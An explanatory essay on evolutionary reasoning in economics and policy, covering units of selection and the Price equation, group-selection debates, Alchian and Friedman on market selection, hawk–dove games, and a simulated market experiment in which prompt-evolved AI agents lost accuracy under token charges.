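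Some of these authors reasoned badly. Seager mistook poverty for bad heredity. Bernhardi argued that war keeps nations healthy because the surviving nations had fought wars, but the nations that perished had fought wars too. Spencer relied on a mechanism of inheritance that biologists later rejected. If we set such arguments aside, fewer opposed conclusions remain, and some of those only appear to conflict. Conquest could have favoured disciplined tribes in early history, as Bagehot argued, and still have had little benefit for Victorian England, as Spencer argued.

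We cannot tell from this history whether a present-day argument repeats one of these mistakes, but the history suggests checking first whether the argument is about competition between individuals, institutions or nations. Most of these writers said a lot about struggle and very little about which of these they meant, though the choice strongly influenced the policy they supported.

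## Which unit is being selected

People can agree on every figure about a population and still draw opposite conclusions from it, because they are counting different things. Imagine a country with two regions, north and south, and 100 firms in each. Some firms share technical know-how with their neighbours, and the others keep theirs secret. In the north 80 firms share, and in the south 20 do. Every firm benefits from the know-how that circulates in its region, including the secretive ones, but sharing takes up staff time. Suppose that the average number of firms each one leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives and any spin-offs that copy its policy, is

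fitness = 1 + 2 × (sharers' proportion in the region) − 0.2 if the firm shares

| | North | South | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a sharer | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 on average |
| Fitness of a secretive firm | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 on average |
| Sharers after one round | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

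The proportion of sharers falls in both regions but rises in the country as a whole, because the north has most of the sharers and grows much faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Suppose the government is deciding whether to fund a laboratory where firms pool their research. One adviser compares firms within each region, correctly finds that secretive firms do better than firms that share, and concludes that the laboratory would prop up a losing practice. Another adviser compares the regions, correctly finds that the sharers' region is pulling ahead, and recommends funding the laboratory.

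### The two-level Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price worked out an equation that separates these two effects. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives it in this form:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w·Δp)

- Δp̄ is the change in the sharers' proportion across the whole country.
- p is the sharers' proportion in a region at the start, and Δp is how much that proportion changes during the round.
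- w is the region's relative fitness, meaning the average fitness of its firms divided by the national average. The north has 2.44 / 1.9, or 1.28, and the south has 1.36 / 1.9, or 0.72.
- Cov(w, p) is the covariance between the two. It is positive if regions with more sharers grow faster, and it measures selection between regions.
- E(w·Δp) is the average change inside the regions, with each region's change multiplied by its relative fitness. It measures selection within regions.

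The covariance is the average of w × p minus the average of w times the average of p, which is 0.585 − 0.5, or +0.085. Inside the regions, the proportion falls by 0.013 in the north and 0.024 in the south, for a weighted average of −0.017. Adding this to the covariance gives the national rise of 0.068, from 50% to 56.8%. If the regions had different numbers of firms, the averages would have to allow for that. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) applies the same structure to biology, using a two-level Price equation for microbes in which the cooperators are at a disadvantage inside every group.

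The result depends heavily on how the sharers are divided between north and south. If the north had started with 60 sharers and the south with 40, the sharers' national proportion would have fallen from 50% to 48.4% under the same fitness rule.

The gain also fades if the regions never mix or split. Sharers trail by 0.2 within each region, so their proportion keeps falling in both. The national figure rises only while the north's part of the total is growing, and that growth stops once nearly every firm is northern. With these numbers, sharers peak at about 70% of the country's firms after five rounds, fall below half in the sixteenth, and are down to about 13% after thirty.

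Sharing lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between regions. The north might split into several regions, some of which happen to have more sharers than others, or sharers might move to be near each other. Mixing all the firms evenly would make things worse, because the regions would then be identical and sharers would still lose ground within each one.

### Tribes and rules

Darwin faced the same conflict when he claimed in *The Descent of Man* that morality gives a tribe an immense advantage. He conceded that the bravest men in a tribe would on average die in larger numbers than the others, and that a man ready to sacrifice his life would often leave no children. He therefore doubted that selection within a tribe could make such men more common. He thought they became more common because people learn that those who help others usually receive help in return, and because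 people want praise and fear blame. He argued that a tribe in which these motives had produced many loyal members would then defeat its neighbours.

Later in the same chapter Darwin turned to civilised nations and counted individuals instead. He wrote that asylums, poor laws and vaccination allow weak people to survive and have children, which must be "highly injurious to the race of man". But he thought withdrawing this help would damage "the noblest part of our nature", and he wanted to keep it for that moral reason. He had also just listed sympathy among the qualities that make tribes victorious. His premises therefore make poor relief look harmful when we count individuals, even though the sympathy behind it looks like an asset when we count tribes. He never estimated which effect was larger.

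Bagehot and Kropotkin also reasoned from the success of groups, but among twentieth-century writers the economist Friedrich Hayek relied most on such reasoning to defend a policy. He argued that people follow many rules, such as those of property and contract, without understanding what the rules do for them. The rules spread because the groups that followed them formed a more efficient order and prevailed over other groups. Hayek concluded that reformers should be wary of redesigning inherited institutions, which may contain more experience than any planner has. Hodgson (1991), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution*, observed that evolutionary ideas had become dominant in Hayek's work by his 1988 book.

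The legal scholar Todd Zywicki notes that Hayek never made completely clear at what level this competition takes place, or whether better rules spread because outsiders adopt them voluntarily or in some other way. That omission matters for Hayek's advice. The spread of a set of rules is some evidence that it served people well if they compared it with another and chose it, but it is mainly evidence of military strength if a conqueror imposed it.

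Viktor Vanberg, an economist otherwise sympathetic to Hayek's liberalism, argues in *Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation* that group selection explains a practice only if some mechanism turns an advantage for the group into a reason for its members to behave that way. He had earlier argued, in the 1986 article *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, that there is no such thing as a "market as such", because every market works under a particular set of rules. Competition among firms therefore can't show which rules to have, since the rules partly determine which firms win.

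*Hayek Reads the Literature on the Emergence of Norms* defends Hayek with a mechanism that covers some cases. It argues that he used group selection to explain which of several stable conventions a society ends up with, not to explain altruism. Suppose merchants in one town settle disputes by written contract and those in another rely on personal reputation. In each town a merchant does best by following the local custom, so nobody makes a sacrifice and selection within the town doesn't erode the custom. If the town with contracts then grows faster, its custom spreads without the fading that affected the sharers.

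This rescues Hayek's theory for self-enforcing conventions, but it gives less support to his caution about reform. A society can get stuck with a stable convention that is worse than an alternative, and if few groups have tried the alternative, competition between groups has hardly tested it. Critics have disagreed about what his theory implies. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010), which defends the theory, reports that critics have called it "fatalistic" and "anti-liberal", among other things.

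### The dispute about group selection

Before the 1960s, biologists often explained a trait by saying that it was good for the group or the species. Martins and Nomura (2026) recount in *Beyond formal equivalence* how George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most of them to stop. Williams argued that selection among individuals usually explained the same traits more simply. Maynard Smith's models suggested that altruism could spread by group selection only under restrictive conditions, such as small groups with little migration between them. Otherwise, selfish individuals would enter the altruistic groups and displace the altruists.

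The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived the idea in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They also used an example of two groups, in which the altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. They thought that many biologists averaged fitness across all groups, found that altruists had the higher average, and called the result individual selection. In their view, this hides the fact that altruists succeed because some groups do better than others.

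*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) makes the most detailed case for applying the idea to human institutions. It describes three processes by which a practice that benefits a group can spread. Groups with the practice may grow, divide or conquer and so replace other groups, members of less successful groups may copy more successful ones, or people may leave badly run groups for better ones. Richerson and colleagues count all three as cultural group selection, though only the first requires any group to disappear.

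They rearrange the Price equation to show when a practice that costs individuals something will spread:

group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F) / F

F, which geneticists write F_ST, is the fraction of the total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if all groups have the same mix and 1 if everyone within a group is alike and the groups differ. For the regions with 80% and 20% sharers, F is 0.36, so the benefit must be at least 1.8 times the cost. The actual ratio is 9, because a region made up entirely of sharers has an average fitness 1.8 higher than a region with none, and sharing costs 0.2. With 60% and 40% sharers, F is 0.04 and the required ratio is 24, so the sharers decline.

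Richerson and colleagues estimated F from surveys of beliefs and behaviour in many kinds of groups, including nations, religions and small political communities. They consistently found values above 0.01, and some above 0.6. They report that cultural differences between neighbouring groups are about ten times as large as genetic ones. This is good evidence that group selection has more cultural than genetic variation to act on. But 0.01 is a low threshold, since at that level the group's benefit must be 99 times the individual's cost, and the surveys don't measure benefits or costs. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how important cultural group selection is compared with rival processes. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) complained that Richerson and colleagues call cultural group selection "essential" in their title, but in their conclusion ask readers only to take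 the hypothesis seriously.

In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) objects to the whole approach. He accepts that natural selection could apply to groups if they produced daughter groups that resembled them, varied blindly, and competed to be more numerous, but says he has never seen a case that meets these conditions. When people call monotheistic religions successful, he argues, they mean that these religions have many followers and much territory, not that they have left more copies than polytheistic ones. New institutions come from leaders trying to solve a problem, so the variation isn't blind. The Roman Empire took over the ancient world as a single empire, not as the last in a line of smaller Roman Empires. Pinker concludes that the term "group selection" adds little to what people have always called history.

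The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replied that Pinker had misunderstood the models. They add up the changes within groups and the differences in what each group contributes to the next generation, which doesn't require groups to copy themselves. The models also don't assume exact copying. In Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book, which founded much of this field, 19 of the 38 models deal with continuous traits that people copy with errors, and early models of cultural evolution already allowed individuals to improve a practice by insight. Henrich also cites a study of 17 camps of Hadza foragers in Tanzania which, he says, found much more variation in cooperativeness between camps than within them, the reverse of what older models of group selection had assumed.

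Pinker and Henrich are partly counting different things. Martins and Nomura distinguish models that track the traits of individuals living in groups from models that track the number of groups. The two-region example tracks firms, while the number of regions stays at two. Pinker's requirement that groups produce daughter groups is therefore not an objection to that example, but it is a serious objection to the claim that long competition among states has perfected their institutions the way natural selection perfected the eye.

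Both sides cite the same research on the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Richerson and colleagues report that the average raid involves 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and that their peers punish cowards. They take this as strong support for selection of norms between ethnic groups. Pinker cites the work as evidence that men desert or hang back unless others shame or beat them, which he would not expect if people had evolved an instinct to die for the group. These readings are compatible, because an ethnic group can win through norms that its members would rather not obey, and Pinker makes the same point about conscription. But selection between groups also requires that groups with such norms have spread at the expense of groups without them, and the raids alone do not show this.

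### When the choice of unit is only bookkeeping

Some disputes about units are about how to add up the effects of a single process. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule says that helping will spread if rb > c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness others gain, and r measures how much more likely than average the recipients are to be helpers too. Biologists usually attribute a positive r to kinship, but r can also be positive among firms. In the two-region example, the average sharer is in a region with 68% sharers and the average secretive firm is in one with 32%, so r is the difference, 0.36. Each sharer adds 0.02 to the fitness of all 100 firms in its region, so b is 2, and c is 0.2. Since rb is 0.72, which is greater than 0.2, the rule predicts that sharers will increase.

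In this method, sharers gain about 9.5 percentage points from being among other sharers and lose about 2.6 from sharing. In the two-level method, selection between regions adds about 8.5 points and selection within them subtracts 1.7. The figures differ because this method counts the whole loss from sharing separately, while the two-level method subtracts part of it from the northern region's growth. Both methods give a total of 6.8 points, and both predict that sharers gain only if r, which equals F here, is above 0.1.

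*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) claims that kin selection and group selection are exactly equivalent. *Price's equation made clear* goes further and calls the decades of argument "largely over nothing". Henrich accepts that the methods often agree and compares them to coordinate systems. An engineer could plot a satellite's orbit from the centre of the Earth or from a passing meteor and get the same orbit, but would find the first much easier.

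Other theorists reject the equivalence. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. Much depends on what b and c stand for. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, van Veelen and his colleagues treat them as fixed payoffs, whereas defenders of the rule estimate them by regression from the current population. Fixed payoffs can mislead when benefits are not additive. If pooled know-how is useless until most firms in a region contribute, for example, no single b describes what one more sharer adds. A regression will still produce an average value, but that value may no longer hold in the next round.

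Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of such models and found that 68 of them took a position on equivalence. Twelve affirmed it without qualification, three rejected it, and the other 53 said either that it depends on the case or that models can be mathematically equivalent and still explain different things. One author classified all the studies, so a second reader could arrive at different counts, but unqualified positions are clearly a minority.

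A minister does not need to settle most of this argument, because when two methods predict the same result from the same facts, choosing between them gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. If one adviser says that firms "really" share because it helps firms like themselves, and another says that the region "really" benefits, both should give the same advice about the laboratory.

### When the unit changes the advice

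The laboratory would be a waste of money if something else explained the north's growth. Suppose the 80 northern firms and 20 southern ones have better machines, which give them a fitness of 1.5, while all other firms have a fitness of 1. The proportion of firms with good machines rises from 50% to 60% in one round, and the Price equation attributes 3.6 of those 10 percentage points to selection between regions. Yet moving a firm to the other region would not change its fitness. Pinker quotes Williams's remark that "a fleet herd of deer" is really a herd of fleet deer, and the north is likewise only a region with many well-equipped firms. In that case, the government should help firms to buy machines instead of promoting regional cooperation.

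The Price equation therefore doesn't identify the cause by itself, as Martins and Nomura stress. For some such cases they recommend contextual analysis, which estimates separately how a firm's success depends on its own practice and on the make-up of its group. In the know-how example, it would give −0.2 for the firm's own sharing and +2 for the proportion of sharers around it. In the machine example, it would give +0.5 for the firm's own machines and zero for its neighbours'.

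Real data would be harder to interpret, since the north might also have a better harbour. It would help to follow firms that moved, or to compare the regions before and after a law made sharing compulsory in only one of them. An investigator also has to look at more than one group. Henrich gives the example of an animal that has eaten its fill and can either let the rest of its food rot or leave it for a random companion. Within a single group, selection favours letting it rot, because feeding a companion raises the average the animal has to beat. Someone who studied only one market could similarly conclude that firms should never give rivals anything, even know-how they have no use for themselves.

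The main candidates for the unit of selection in social and technological competition are routines, firms, industries and states. The table uses the failing shipyard example again and assumes that the government wants good ships.

| Unit | What has to persist and spread | What to do about the failing yard | Evidence for this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A single method, such as a way of welding | Let it close, but help its workers and methods move to other yards | The method works equally well in yards that copy it |
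| Firm | A set of habits that only work together | Let it close if its habits are bad, and consider a loan if a good yard was unlucky | Spin-offs perform like their parent, while rivals that hire a few of its staff do not |
| Industry | Shared suppliers, training and know-how | Keep it open if other yards depend on it | Similar yards do better where there are more good neighbours, and worse after neighbours close |
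| State | Laws and public institutions | Judge it by what it adds to the country's security and revenue | Countries gain or lose ground after changing an institution, compared with similar countries that did not |

Richerson and colleagues collect evidence on several of these rows. Much of a firm's know-how is tacit, so rivals struggle to acquire it even by hiring selectively, and laser firms that split off from others inherit their parents' capacities. Those findings support treating the firm, rather than the single routine, as the unit of selection, at least in industries of that kind. For Silicon Valley, they emphasise the industry. New firms form easily there, staff move often, and gossip about reputations makes it harder for dishonest people to exploit this movement.

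Their history of synthetic dyes shows how much the choice of unit can matter. British firms made the first synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century, but by 1900 German firms dominated the world market. Firms entered and left the German industry at a higher rate, so German firms tried out more business practices, while the British pioneers suffered from a lack of early competition. German firms had also persuaded provincial governments to support university research chemists, whose students went on to work for the dye companies and helped create the first industrial research laboratories.

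A British minister in 1900 might have encouraged new companies to compete with the old ones if he thought the firm was the unit being selected, or paid for university chemistry if he thought it was the state. Both causes were at work in Germany, so we cannot tell from the dye industry alone how much each contributed. A historian could look for German industries with as much competition but little university research, and for industries elsewhere with similar research but few competitors.

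Even knowing which unit is being selected would not settle whose interests the minister should serve. Pinker points out that if virtue meant making sacrifices to help one's own group compete with others, fascism would be the most virtuous ideology. A government can accept that competition selects among states and still judge its dye policy by the wages and health of the people who work with the dyes.

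## What the environment rewards

Two advisers who agree that the firm is the unit of selection may still disagree about which firms will survive. Survival depends on what the environment rewards, and governments partly decide this, for example when they write bankruptcy law. So if an adviser tells a minister to base policy on the results of competition, those results may be effects of her own earlier decisions.

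In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick it, and an observer might take them for good planners. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic pattern changes although nobody has changed route. A government that concluded from the original traffic that travellers prefer the first road would be mistaken, because the pattern depended only on where the petrol was.

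### Profit without foresight

Alchian wanted to replace the textbook assumption that firms maximise their profits. A manager who cannot foresee the future faces a range of possible profits from every decision. If one project has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of a large loss, the manager cannot choose between them just by trying to maximise profit.

But firms do not need to understand what makes them survive. Whether a firm survives depends on its profits or losses, whatever its managers intended. It also only needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner in Alchian's example wins the race even if all the runners loaf.

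This lets an economist predict the effect of a policy even if no firm responds to it. Suppose one shipyard uses 100 workers and 2 cranes to build a ship, and another uses 60 workers and 5 cranes. For each ship, a worker costs £10,000 and a crane £150,000. A ship costs the first yard £1.3 million and the second £1.35 million, so the first has the advantage. If a new law raises the cost of a worker to £12,000, the costs become £1.5 million and £1.47 million, and the advantage passes to the second yard even though neither manager has changed anything. Alchian made the same point about surveys. Even if every businessman says he never adjusts his workforce when wages rise, the average number of workers per machine can fall, because firms that use more labour are more likely to fail.

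An opponent of the wage law could say that competition had shown the first yard's method was the fittest. A few years after the law passed, a supporter could say the same about the second yard's method. Both would be right about which yard was winning, but that isn't a reason to choose one wage over the other.

Alchian also warned against reading too much into long survival. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs kept playing, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a century doesn't show that it is well run, unless we know how many companies started with it and what risks they took.

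### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman made a bolder argument in a 1953 essay on economic method. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) quotes the main passage, in which he allows that a firm's behaviour may come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Firms that happen to act like well-informed profit maximisers will prosper and expand. The others will lose resources and survive only if outsiders supply more. Economists can therefore assume that firms maximise profits, even if managers don't think that way.

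This goes further than Alchian, because a firm can beat its rivals without doing as well as possible. Even so, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value his paper as a defence of maximisation, while evolutionary economists praise it for reviving their approach after the Second World War.

Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that such biological analogies leave out deliberate human decisions. Sidney Winter's criticism applies even if we ignore those decisions. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) asked whether selection would have the effect Friedman expected. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that he built simple models of an industry and found that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

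*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the models economists have built since. Friedman's conclusion holds in one by Winter and Richard Nelson, where prices stay fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their profits. Profit maximisers therefore grow fastest and take over. But in real markets prices change as firms grow. If efficient yards all need the same special steel, for example, their expansion may make it too expensive for them. Blume and Easley showed in an earlier model that such changes can keep an industry from ever settling down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

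Market competition sometimes favours cautious firms over those that maximise profit. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose earnings vary at random. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays the rest to its owners, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that hoards cash is worth less to its owners but can last longer.

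In a market with few competitors, a firm can also survive by harming its rivals. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm may improve its relative chances by giving up some profit if its rivals lose more. Suppose two shipyards would each earn £10 million, but one starts a price war that leaves it with £6 million and its rival with £2 million. If investors will support only the more profitable yard, the one that started the price war survives.

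*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* adds that size and luck also affect which companies selection favours. Large companies often have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so they can survive as weak competitors, while a small company without this protection has to be a strong one. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results increasingly come from lucky firms, and selection can end up working against the most skilful firms.

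In financial markets, saving matters as well as good judgement. Blume and Easley report that if investors are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth. When some of those trades are unavailable, as in real markets, optimists may push an asset's price so high that better-informed investors sensibly spend more now and save less, and their share of the market shrinks.

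Most of these results come from models, which show that selection can favour inefficient firms but not how often it does. *A Tale of Two Classics* likens Friedman's defence to "naive adaptationism", the habit of assuming without adequate proof that a trait exists because it is useful. It recommends treating usefulness as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives, which seems right for firms too. Friedman was defending a way of doing economics, but anyone who uses his passage to argue that regulators should leave surviving firms alone has to show that their industry rewards efficiency.

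Even then, "efficient" in this sense means profitable for the firm's owners. A yard that dumps its waste paint in the river has lower costs than one that pays for disposal, and competition will favour it until a court or a tax office makes dumping expensive.

### Frank and Ridley

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, thinks that competition often rewards effort that has no overall benefit. In *The Darwin Economy* (2011) he describes bull elk, which fight with their antlers for access to females. A bull with bigger antlers than its rivals leaves more offspring, but big antlers also make it harder to escape from wolves through woodland. If all the bulls had antlers half the size, the same bulls would win the same fights, and all of them could escape more easily. But a single bull with smaller antlers would lose its fights.

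Frank argues that much human spending works the same way. Parents bid against each other for houses near good schools, but however much they all pay, half the children go to schools in the bottom half. He proposes a progressive consumption tax. Each household would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, at rates that rise with its spending. Rich families would then build smaller mansions, and in Frank's view would enjoy them about as much, because their neighbours' mansions would be smaller too.

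The British science writer Matt Ridley also reasons from evolution, but wants less government. In *The Evolution of Everything* (2015) he argues that language, morality, technology and markets all developed by trial and error with nobody in charge, and that planners tend to get the credit for this order but mostly obstruct it. In *The Rational Optimist* (2010) he gave the example of artificial light, where an hour's work earned about ten minutes of reading light in 1800 and 300 days' worth by the time he was writing.

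Both men accept that competition shapes what people do, but they disagree about how much of the gain from competing is relative. One way to find out is to look at what is left after everyone has matched a competitor's move. If a manufacturer invents a cheaper lamp and its rivals copy it, customers still have cheaper light. If a family buys a bigger house to stand out and its neighbours do the same, the family has more room but no longer stands out.

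There is evidence on both sides of this question. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, innovators in American business kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that consumers received most of the rest. This supports Ridley because it suggests that people who compete by inventing things mostly benefit others.

Frank can cite research on how people react to each other's wealth. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. Far fewer chose a shorter holiday that was still longer than other people's. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans with richer neighbours reported being less happy than others on the same income.

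Surveys don't measure behaviour directly, and people with richer neighbours may differ in other ways. A Dutch lottery provides a cleaner test, because each week it picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the ticket-holders who live there. Peter Kuhn and colleagues found in 2011 that non-participants who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other non-participants. This is good evidence that some spending is a response to neighbours, though it doesn't show that the winners' neighbours were worse off.

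These findings are consistent if competition is mostly productive for lamps and partly wasteful for cars and houses. The right tax rate would depend heavily on the wasteful share across a whole economy, which no one has measured. A high tax on all spending would reduce wasteful spending on status but would also discourage people from buying useful new things.

Better measurements would leave some disagreements unresolved. Ridley doubts that officials would use a tax well even if the theory were correct, which is a separate factual question. Some liberals also hold that discomfort at a neighbour's success isn't the kind of harm a government should tax, and this disagreement could persist however much research is done.

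### Hawks and doves

Antlers are an example of frequency dependence, in which a trait's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Biologists often study it with the hawk–dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Animals of the same species meet in random pairs to contest a prize worth V, and each behaves as either a hawk or a dove. Hawks fight until one of them is injured, which lowers its fitness by C. Doves only display, and retreat if the other animal attacks.

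With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the possible results are:

- Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, for an average of −3.
- A hawk that meets a dove gets 4, and the dove gets 0.
- Two doves have an even chance of the prize, for an average of 2.

These payoffs are additions to or subtractions from the number of offspring an animal would otherwise leave. If h is the share of hawks in the population, the averages are

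hawk: −3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 7h

dove: 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h

The two are equal when h is 0.4. If hawks make up 30% of the population, a hawk averages 1.9 and a dove 1.4, so hawks increase. At 50%, a hawk averages 0.5 and a dove 1, so hawks decline. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C, as long as the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize. Otherwise, hawks take over completely.

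| Injury cost (prize = 4) | Stable share of hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 |

Doves in an all-dove population would average 2 per contest, but a hawk that entered it would get 4 every time, so the population would not remain all doves.

Suppose an adviser wants to make fights less harmful. Halving the injury cost from 10 to 5 doubles the share of hawks, which raises the proportion of contests between two hawks from 16% to 64% and lowers the average payoff from 1.2 to 0.4. But halving the cost from 4 to 2 raises the average payoff from 0 to 1, because all the animals were already fighting. So even if selection favours aggression, we can't tell whether limiting the damage would help without comparing the injury cost with the value of the prize.

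The rules can also change which behaviour is stable. Maynard Smith considered a strategy in which an animal fights for territory it already holds but backs down on another's. If each animal is the owner in half its contests, a population that follows this rule averages 2, and nobody gets hurt. If an injury means a loss of 10, a hawk that enters this population gains 4 against intruders and averages −3 against owners, for an overall average of 0.5. The rule therefore persists without any authority to enforce it, as Ridley might expect. But if the loss from injury is less than 4, hawks do better than the animals that respect ownership, and the rule breaks down. People, unlike elk and other animals, can agree on penalties, so in a human society the law partly determines this loss.

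The game leaves out much about real opponents, who differ in strength, remember each other and choose whom to challenge. Its numbers are therefore not a direct forecast of wars or lawsuits.

### A market for wrong answers

In all these cases the environment rewards a trait directly. Selection can also spread an unrewarded trait if it occurs together with a rewarded one. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes disadvantageous traits that "hitchhike" alongside favoured ones. Biologists call traits correlated when they change together because they have a shared basis.

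Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, demonstrated the effect with AI agents. They created populations of 20 agents that all ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

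Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for an error. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of one) the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model write a variation of that survivor's prompt. The agents couldn't plan around the payment rules because they never learned them, received no feedback and had no memory. In a neutral condition without payments, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with varied copies of other randomly chosen agents.

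Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table gives the averages for the first and last rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

With a fine of 500, an agent needs to get 80% of its answers right to break even. At the initial 37% it lost an average of 215 units a round, and at 94% it gained 70. In the other market, a wrong answer earned as much as a correct one, so agents gained nothing by being accurate. But agents that wrote out their working were more often right and also used more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. Selection for short answers therefore also removed the working that made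 answers correct.

The surviving prompts show the difference. One from the market with fines included the words "Double-check your calculations", while one from the market that charged for tokens began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. As in Alchian's race, they only had to do better than the others. They were still not doing well in absolute terms, since an agent that uses 160 tokens to earn 100 units loses 60.

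The results are harder to interpret because accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%, without any selection. That rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but ten runs could easily be too few to detect a real effect. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate. This would be a mutation bias, a tendency for new variants to differ from their parents in a particular direction. If so, part of the rise to 94% in the market with fines was due to the rewriting. Accuracy there still ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041), but the increase in tokens was not significantly larger. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the apparent bias.

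The market was also very artificial, with one model, one kind of problem, and no customers who could refuse to buy wrong answers. The agents did not trade or communicate, and the researchers had adjusted some settings in a pilot study. The experiment shows that selection can lower quality without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens among AI agents in real use. Charges and limits on tokens are common in real systems, but many buyers also check the work.

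Someone who predicts that competition will make AI agents more accurate could cite the first market, and someone who predicts the opposite could cite the second. Both would need to know what buyers pay for. An agent with the final averages from the first market uses 283 more tokens per answer than one with those from the second, and makes 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. If tokens also cost money, the more accurate agent would do better only if the fine were more than roughly 340 units per error (283 / 0.84). Both agents would still go bankrupt at a payment of 100 per answer, so the buyer would also have to pay more. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up market that charges for both tokens and errors.

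## How fast selection works compared with learning and design

The AI agents in the token market lost most of their accuracy in 25 rounds. If shipyards changed at that pace and each round lasted a year, a minister would have 25 years to react, and the yards' managers would have just as long to notice the problem and fix it themselves.

The time a type needs to spread follows from the update rule for two types. It is easiest to calculate with odds. A type that makes up 20% of a population has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In each round, the rule multiplies A's odds by the ratio of the two fitnesses, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every time. Therefore

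rounds needed = (log odds at the end − log odds at the start) / ln(wA/wB)

where the log odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)). To go from 1% to 99%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99. That is a 9,801-fold increase, and its natural logarithm is 9.19.

| Fitness advantage of A | Rounds from 1% to 99% | Rounds from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 442 |
| 5% | 188 | 90 |
| 10% | 96 | 46 |
| 50% | 23 | 11 |

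A type's starting share matters less than one might expect. With a 5% advantage, a type that starts at one in a million needs 377 rounds to reach 99%, only twice as many as one that starts at 1%. But the early growth is easy to miss, because the type that starts at 1% takes 49 rounds to reach 10%.

The formula assumes that the fitness ratio stays the same. It doesn't apply to hawks and doves, whose relative fitness changes as hawks become more common.

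### When the environment changes first

Suppose a new shipbuilding method gives yards a 5% advantage in each yearly round of selection, but another invention makes the method obsolete after 30 years. If 1% of yards use it at the start, only about 4% will use it by the time it becomes obsolete. With a 50% advantage, nearly every yard would. So when selection is slow, the survivors may be well suited to conditions that no longer exist, or to no particular conditions.

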